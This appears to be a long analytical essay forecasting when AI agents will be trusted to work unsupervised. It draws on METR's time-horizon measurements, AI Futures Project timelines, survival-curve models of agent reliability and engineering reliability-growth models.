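Earlier general-purpose technologies provide almost no information about when a company will first sell an unsupervised agent service. Nobody had to approve each turn of an electric motor, so motors ran unsupervised from the day the first customer switched one on. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that diffusion will take decades even if such a service is already on sale.

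In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, with no human corrections during the final run. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026) criticised Google for withholding the code, the logs and a prompt of thousands of lines, but accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods.

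The one claim about trust in Narayanan's keynote is that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. By this rule, a firm could let a general agent sort customer requests alone, but would need a purpose-built system to make large payments unsupervised. He did not say when the rule will stop applying.

This reference class is more useful for the survey question about when agents will do half of all suitable day-long tasks. Electricity's share of factory power grew by roughly 12% a year between 1900 and the early 1920s. If agents do 2% of those tasks unsupervised in 2027, the same guess used for the robots, that growth rate would bring them to 50% in about 2056. Counting 40 years from the coding agents of 2025 gives 2065. Narayanan expects firms to have fundamentally reorganised work in "a couple of decades",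 or by the mid-2040s. If the share instead grew at 55% a year, as generative AI's work hours have, it would pass 50% in 2034, but those hours are mostly supervised and the rate comes from the early years of adoption, when growth is easier.

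## The case for extrapolating from agents themselves

The precedents of driving, robots and software suggest dates between 2025 and 2035 for the first paid, unsupervised agent service, depending on which precedent agents most resemble. Forecasters don't have to settle that question if they extrapolate from agents' own test results, which cover models released since 2019 on a single scale.

Forecasters who extrapolate from a trend in agents' performance also find out sooner when they are wrong. Someone who used the adoption of electricity as a reference class in 2025 may not learn until the 2030s whether it was a good guide, whereas the trend can be checked against a new model every few months. The weakness is that a few dozen models on one curve are still a single case, so they show how fast agents have improved but not how often such trends speed up or slow down.

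### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps the record that most forecasters extend. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect tasks that a program can score. The first suite had 170, from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to making a trading program run much faster on graphics chips (eight hours).
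2. Time skilled people on them. The contractors had about five years' experience on average, and their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and made estimates.
3. Run each agent about eight times on every task, and count each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones.
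5. Plot each model's horizon against its release date.

The curve in step 4 is:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%. Setting the chance of success to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

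GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The trend since 2025

In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the shorter times are partly due to the choice of tasks.

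| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

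The intervals widen because the strongest models can complete nearly every task in the suite. When METR published its March measurement of Mythos in May, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published its next revision, with much longer tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This is secondhand, but it fits the earlier figures. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that pace.

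For delegation, the 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter and doubled at almost the same rate. GPT-5 fitted this ratio on the original tasks, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, roughly one working day.

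People who extended the trend have mostly been too cautious. Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching that from 40 hours takes two more doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at the current pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

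Some people erred in the other direction by assuming that each doubling would take less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's post read one such curve, from the *AI 2027* scenario, as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The leader at that time was Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of about one hour.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

That scenario came from the AI Futures Project, which became the best-known user of this approach. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence within 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

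The group's later forecasts use two milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, comes when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, comes when the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
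|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |

The group checks its own work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians earlier, partly because METR's trend had sped up. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years in eight months, so an outsider using one of these dates should allow for an error of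 at least two years. The forecasters' own ranges are also wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The group no longer relies mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is now $U_0$, the milestone needs $U_1$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is:

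$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey. With the other values unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives one in 2027.

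The November forecast followed new evidence from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

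Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Extrapolating recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, they got a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

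Cotra came to a similar view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimated that AI might have to speed up researchers' labour about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because labour is only one input. She also thought the effect could compound.

This is a serious argument, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main published measure, an index of benchmark scores, shows progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure is 1.4 when models from every developer are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecasting model had given a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-times acceleration by November. When a result is that surprising, either the model or the measurement is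 probably wrong. The group decided that its model was wrong, but readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have good reason to keep some doubt about the measurement.

The milestones also describe one unusual employer. A company with no human researchers would have nobody to check its agents' research, so it would by definition be giving them long unsupervised tasks. A forecaster can learn very little from this about when an insurer would let an agent settle claims.

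### Why a horizon is not a length of safe delegation

METR warns that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent also fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with EY's software robots, a firm would have to know which tasks the agent does reliably before it could leave those tasks unchecked.

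The hours are also those of METR's contractors, who come to each task with little background, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success matched what we would expect from the contractors' times. So a 40-hour task in METR's suite might take an experienced insider only two to eight hours. A forecasting question about "eight skilled human hours" therefore needs to specify how much background the worker has.

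The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most here. In METR's January suite, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which he could not test.

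Finally, the tasks are tidier than most paid work. They come with clear instructions, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

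METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

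### Does the gap stay the same size?

Defenders of the trend have a good reply to most of these objections. If agents' horizons on real work are ten times shorter than on METR's tasks but grow just as fast, agents are only 3.3 doublings behind on real work, a delay of 12 months at the current pace or 23 months at the original one. Kwa and colleagues made this argument and found that agents had improved about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the tidier half. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels.

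The reply fails if the gap is growing, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it is. He compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. For the best model on 1 September, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared benchmark and internal horizons for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

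Critics have objected that the index he used may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible. The last objection matters a lot at an 80% success rate, because if a quarter of the short tasks people hand to agents are impossible as written, no agent can reach 80% even on those. Four months is also a very short period from which to estimate a growth rate. Still, the internal tasks are real jobs that employees wanted done, so they are closer to deployment than anything in METR's suite. If the ratio stays at 33, the delay is 18 months at the current pace, but if it keeps growing, METR's trend cannot be used to date deployment.

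### Dates from the trend

Suppose the target is an 80% success rate on tasks that take an experienced insider eight hours. With a current horizon $H_0$, a required horizon $H_1$ and a doubling time $d$, the wait is $d\,\log_2(H_1/H_0)$. On METR's tasks, the current 80% horizon is about eight contractor hours, and the target is 5 to 18 times that. By OpenAI's internal figure, the current horizon is 12 minutes, so it must grow by a factor of 40 to reach eight hours.

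| Starting point | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, adjusted for insiders | Mid-2027 to early 2028 | Early 2028 to spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's internal horizon | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |

The dates are closer together than the starting points because halving a starting point delays the date by only one doubling time. The dates would be later if agents' performance on real work improved more slowly than even the original trend.

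An 80% success rate is also below 90%, the first of Karpathy's nines, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure a horizon at 99%. The table therefore gives dates for a capability rather than for deployment. In well-tested software, a vendor could start selling unsupervised work around those dates or earlier, but one failure in five is far too many for payments or legal filings.

The trend provides no information about how widely agents will be used. In METR's tests, agents don't need a bank's permission or an auditor's signature, and nobody loses money when they fail. A forecaster who accepts the AI Futures Project's odds for 2028 still has to start with the adoption rate of robots, office software or electricity, then decide how much agents could speed up adoption.

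## How an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the minimum that METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, fails about half of the tasks that take a person two working days. Before letting it work unsupervised, a manager would want to know how short a task has to be for the agent to fail only once in 100 attempts. Nobody has measured that length, so forecasters have to estimate it from a curve relating success rate to task length. Three reasonable curves that all pass through 50% at 16 hours give estimates of 50 seconds, 5 minutes and 14 minutes.

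### Survival curves and hazard rates

These curves come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last. An agent's survival curve, $S(t)$, is the chance that it gets through a task of length $t$ without a mistake that ruins the result. Its hazard rate, $\lambda(t)$, is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, per unit of length:

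$$\lambda(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

Task length again means the time a person would need, so a hazard rate of 4% an hour is a 4% chance that the agent fails during the next piece of work that would take a person an hour.

### Three curves through one point

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant throughout a task. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve does. The survival curve is then:

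$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, which behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Ord's explanation is that a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them ruins the whole. An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.99 and solving for $t$ gives the 99% horizon:

$$t_{99} = h \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} = 960 \text{ minutes} \times 0.0145 \approx 14 \text{ minutes}$$

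A 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, is ten half-lives long. The agent's chance of completing it is $2^{-10}$, or 0.1%.

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, $k$, that lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the hazard rate is constant. A $k$ below 1 means that it falls as the agent gets further into the task, and a $k$ above 1 means that it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. With $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is much shorter:

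$$t_{99} = 960 \text{ minutes} \times 0.0145^{1/0.6} \approx 0.83 \text{ minutes} \approx 50 \text{ seconds}$$

The agent does better on the 160-hour task, though. Since $10^{0.6}$ is 3.98, its chance of success is $2^{-3.98}$, or about 6%.

The third curve is the one METR fits to its results, $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$, which is called log-logistic. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate $p$ as $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. A slope of $\beta = 0.87$, which matches the gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% horizons, lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. With that slope:

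$$t_{99} = 960 \text{ minutes} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.87} \approx 5 \text{ minutes}$$

On the 160-hour task, $10^{0.87}$ is 7.4, so the chance of success is 1/8.4, or 12%.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
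| 99.9% horizon | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 12% | 6% |
| Years per extra nine, if horizons double every 7 months | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Years per extra nine, if horizons double every 3.6 months | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are for a task of fixed length. Adding a nine of reliability on that task requires the agent's horizon to grow by a factor of about 10 under constant hazard, 14 under the log-logistic curve and 46 under the Weibull. If horizons grow exponentially, each nine takes the same amount of time, which is what Karpathy observed at Tesla. At the original pace of progress, the time per nine under constant hazard falls within his range of 1.7 to 2.5 years, but this is partly luck, since it drops to one year at the current pace.

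The calculation assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. METR has shown this only for 50% and 80%, though it expects the same trend at higher success rates. The talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* treats even the match between the 50% and 80% horizons as a puzzle, because 80% seems much harder to reach. A web version of Ord's essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), offers an explanation that works for any survival curve. If better models halve the hazard rate at every point in a task, the curve stretches to twice its length, and every horizon doubles.

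### Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The following month, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. Hamilton's fits persuaded him because every model had a $k$ significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

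The values of $k$ for agents clustered around 0.6 and barely changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but it declined in the same way as the task went on. For METR's human contractors, $k$ was about 0.37. People with the same 16-hour horizon as the agent in the example would complete about 20% of 160-hour tasks, compared with the agent's 6%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range of $k$ for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. A $k$ of 0.9 would lengthen the 99% horizon in the example from 50 seconds to 9 minutes. The human value of $k$ implies that people with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds, which is too short for almost any task. The Weibull curve probably fails this far from the data, at least for people.

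Ord was also puzzled by the result for Claude Opus 4.5. It had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he had expected its $k$ to be closer to the human value. The fit gave it about the same $k$ as other agents, and he suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

### Why the data can't settle it

Ord gave up constant hazard and leans towards the Weibull curve, but only because he finds it more plausible in advance. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better. When each curve is fitted to the data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. (The gap in the example is only sixfold because it uses typical parameters instead of fitting both curves to one model.) Ord concluded more broadly that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

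METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A log-logistic curve with a single slope for all agents did best. The Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve, which is unsurprising because the two are almost identical where METR has data. No task in METR's January suite is longer than 30 hours, and at that length the log-logistic curve in the example gives a 37% chance of success and the Weibull gives 36%.

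For short tasks, where failures are rare, the two curves imply different failure rates. At five minutes, the log-logistic curve implies one failure in 100 and the Weibull implies three. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite has only 228. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or unfair. If 2% were, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

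A few failures on very short tasks also distort the log-logistic fit by making the whole curve shallower, because the curve implies near-certain success on those tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Theory doesn't single out a curve either. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' evaluations of AI output on real labour-market tasks, derives both METR's curve and a Weibull curve from a model in which an agent continues until its first fatal mistake. The model gives METR's curve if the number of critical steps the agent survives follows a log-logistic distribution. It gives a Weibull curve if fatal mistakes arrive at a rate that is constant or changes as a power of task length.

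All three curves could be wrong about short tasks, because they assume that difficulty rises smoothly with length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship from the data without that assumption. They found that in METR's suite, difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though a five-hour task is much harder than a half-hour one. Two of the 99% horizons in the example, 5 and 14 minutes, fall in that range. If real work has the same pattern, an agent that reached 99% on five-minute tasks might soon reach it on half-hour tasks too.

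### Recovery, or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard rate could mean that agents notice and repair their mistakes, or that an agent that gets through the first hour has found an approach that works. Either would be encouraging for long tasks. But the rate can also fall when agents never recover from mistakes, if the data mix easy tasks with hard ones. Ord had already pointed this out in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

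Suppose that half of a finance department's tasks are reconciling bank records, for which the agent has a half-life of 100 hours. The other half are resolving disputes with suppliers, for which its half-life is 5 hours. The hazard rate is constant for both, and the combined survival curve is:

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-t/100} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-t/5}$$

This curve also passes through 50% at 16 hours. The average hazard rate is 7.3% an hour at the start of a task. It falls to 2.1% an hour by 16 hours, even though neither kind of task becomes safer as it goes on, because most of the disputes have failed by then and reconciliations make up 89% of the tasks still going.

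Zhao proved that any log-logistic curve with a $\beta$ of 1 or less, such as METR's, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. It could even come from tasks whose hazard rates rise. Hamilton's values of $k$ therefore describe METR's collection of tasks and can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

Running the same task more than once provides more information. If difficulty is the only thing that two runs share, the chance that both succeed is:

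$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

$k$ describes the hazard within a task, after allowing for differences between tasks. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Zhao applied this approach to METR's data and found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. In the January suite, the estimates for nine of the ten leading models pointed to a rising hazard rate, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

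This method's own weak point is its assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued. In three more experiments, one with a different model, extending the task also made the shared steps harder. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

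Long tasks may therefore be harder from the beginning, as well as having more steps where an agent can fail. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. This supports splitting long jobs into stages, as factories do, although a person or another system has to check the intermediate answer. The test also used chains of arithmetic, which are very different from office work, so the result may not carry over.

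The direct evidence on whether agents recover from errors comes from weak models. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on synthetic tasks and found that they rarely recovered. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool at each step. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four steps, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight and 27% with 16. Across long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

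Mittal interprets the decline in the share of correct steps as a rising hazard rate. But the share would also fall under a constant hazard rate if one mistake spoiled every later step, so the result is better evidence that the agents didn't recover from mistakes than that their hazard rate rose. Current agents are much stronger and may correct more of their mistakes.

### Starting with the reliable tasks

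Several results suggest that failures cluster by task. METR found that tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon split roughly evenly between those the model always passed, always failed and sometimes passed. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the agent and the length of the task.

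Researchers disagree about how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. On randomly chosen tasks, the estimate was 0.8 minutes, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of the apparent variation probably came from tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured. The statistician's own statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading AI models.

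The clustering matters for deployment because a firm can hand over some kinds of task before others. In the finance department, the 99% horizon is 8 minutes across all tasks, but 4 minutes for disputes and 87 minutes for reconciliations. The overall horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach 87 minutes, which would take about one year at the current pace or two at the original pace. If the firm waited for that, it would spend the time checking reconciliations that were already reliable enough to leave unchecked.

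A forecast of the first unsupervised service should therefore use the agent's success rate on the kinds of work it does most reliably. Its average success rate across all kinds of work is more relevant to forecasts of wide use, since half of all suitable tasks will include many that are harder than reconciling records.

This advantage depends on telling the tasks apart in advance. Suppose an agent's tasks split into equal thirds, as GPT-5's roughly did, with success rates of 100%, 50% and 0%. A firm wants to leave only the reliable third unchecked, and its sorting method leaves 95% of those tasks unchecked. If it also leaves 2% of the other tasks unchecked, the agent succeeds on 97% of the unchecked tasks. To reach 99%, the firm can leave at most about one in 150 of the other tasks unchecked.

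Sorting by kind of work, such as reconciliations and disputes, may be accurate enough if the kinds differ enough. Sorting is harder when two requests look alike but one contains an unusual complication. Test results can also overstate how reliably an agent does a kind of task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing all eight runs in a typical METR test, so GPT-5 would probably sometimes fail some of the tasks on which it "always" succeeded.

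## How fast rare failures are found and removed

If an agent's time horizon keeps doubling, each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) should take about as long as the last, but only if the agent's rarest failures disappear as fast as its common ones. Rare failures may take longer to remove because developers usually have to see a failure before they can fix it. The delay depends on how many kinds of failure there are, how often agents run, and how many failures a better model avoids without anyone having seen them.

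### Average cases and worst cases

*Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) asks why self-driving cars seemed stuck while language and image models improved so quickly. Vance's explanation was that benchmarks score average performance, while driving and many other jobs require worst-case performance as good as a person's. The best models read handwritten digits correctly about 99.9% of the time, or three nines, and the remaining errors hardly matter. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, one decision in ten billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. The most reliable text generator that Vance cited had between four and five nines. Like Karpathy, Vance expected each further nine to take about as much work as the last.

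Commenters objected to the figure of ten nines. Drivers make many small mistakes and correct them, so one bad decision rarely kills anyone. The ten nines therefore measure the reliability of drivers, cars and roads together. Surgery used to be much deadlier, and it became safer through better tools, procedures and training. A firm could similarly gain nines by building checks and an undo function around an agent that still makes mistakes. One commenter suggested that a digit reader could reach six or seven nines by giving no answer in the most confusing 0.2% of cases. That works only if the program can identify those cases.

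Vance's distinction still holds after these corrections. Common situations make up most of a benchmark score, and developers see and fix failures in those situations first, so a rising score can be weak evidence of how an agent handles rare ones.

### A model of the long tail

A simple model shows how much harder the rare situations are to remove. Suppose an agent pays invoices. Most invoices are routine, some are in a foreign currency, and once in a while one comes from a supplier that has just merged with another. Number the types of situation from the most common to the rarest, and let type $i$ make up this share of runs:

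$$p_i = C\,i^{-a}$$

The exponent $a$, which must be above 1, sets how quickly the types get rarer, and $C$ makes the shares add up to 1. With $a = 2$, the most common type accounts for 61% of runs, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%.

Now suppose that the agent fails on every type until it has met it once, after which developers fix that type for good. The chance that type $i$ is still unmet after $n$ runs is $(1-p_i)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np_i}$. The chance that the next run fails is therefore:

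$$f(n) = \sum_i p_i\,e^{-n p_i}$$

After $n$ runs, the agent has probably met the types that are much more common than one in $n$, but few of those that are much rarer. The border lies near type $(Cn)^{1/a}$. Adding up the shares of all the types beyond it gives:

$$f(n) \propto n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

With $a = 2$, the failure rate is about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$. The agent reaches a 90% success rate after about 48 runs, 99% after 4,800 and 99.9% after 480,000, so each additional nine takes 100 times as many runs as the one before.

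If the agent did the same number of runs every year, each nine would also take about 100 times as long. Nines arrive at regular intervals only while the total number of runs grows exponentially. If the total doubles every $D$ years, the time per nine is:

$$T = D\,\log_2(10) \times \frac{a}{a-1}$$

| Exponent $a$ | Increase in runs per extra nine | Years per nine, if runs double yearly | Years per nine, if runs double every four months |
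|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100 times | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 32 times | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Nobody has measured $a$ for office work. The faster growth rate is also hard to sustain. With $a = 2$, three more nines of reliability take a million times as many runs, so a vendor whose agent has paid a million invoices would need it to pay a trillion.

The model leaves out that one fix often cures related problems. If each fix also cured 100 equally rare types of failure, the agent would have one more nine of reliability after any given number of runs, but the next nine would still take 100 times as many runs.

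A general-purpose agent's failure rate on each job falls more slowly, because its runs are spread over many jobs. With a million runs on one job, its failure rate would be about 0.07%. If the same million runs were divided equally among 100 jobs with nothing in common, the rate would be 0.7% on each. This is another reason to expect the first unsupervised services to be narrow.

Developers also have to notice a failure before they can fix it. If they notice one in ten, the failure rate after a given number of runs is about three times as high as it would be if they noticed every one. Some failures are easy to miss. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical essay from 2026, cites a benchmark of programming tasks on which the best system wrote working code 72.6% of the time but secure code only 29% of the time. A firm that tested only whether the code worked would have missed most of the security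 problems. Fixes can also fail, as Waymo's did in construction zones.

### What engineers have found with other machines

Engineers have studied this pattern, which they call reliability growth, since the 1960s. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failures of aircraft equipment against total operating hours, $t$. On logarithmic scales, the failure rate fell along a straight line, so it was proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model for the US Army, known as the Crow-AMSAA model. It treats failures as random events whose expected total grows as $t^{1-\alpha}$, which lets engineers put error bars on the trend.

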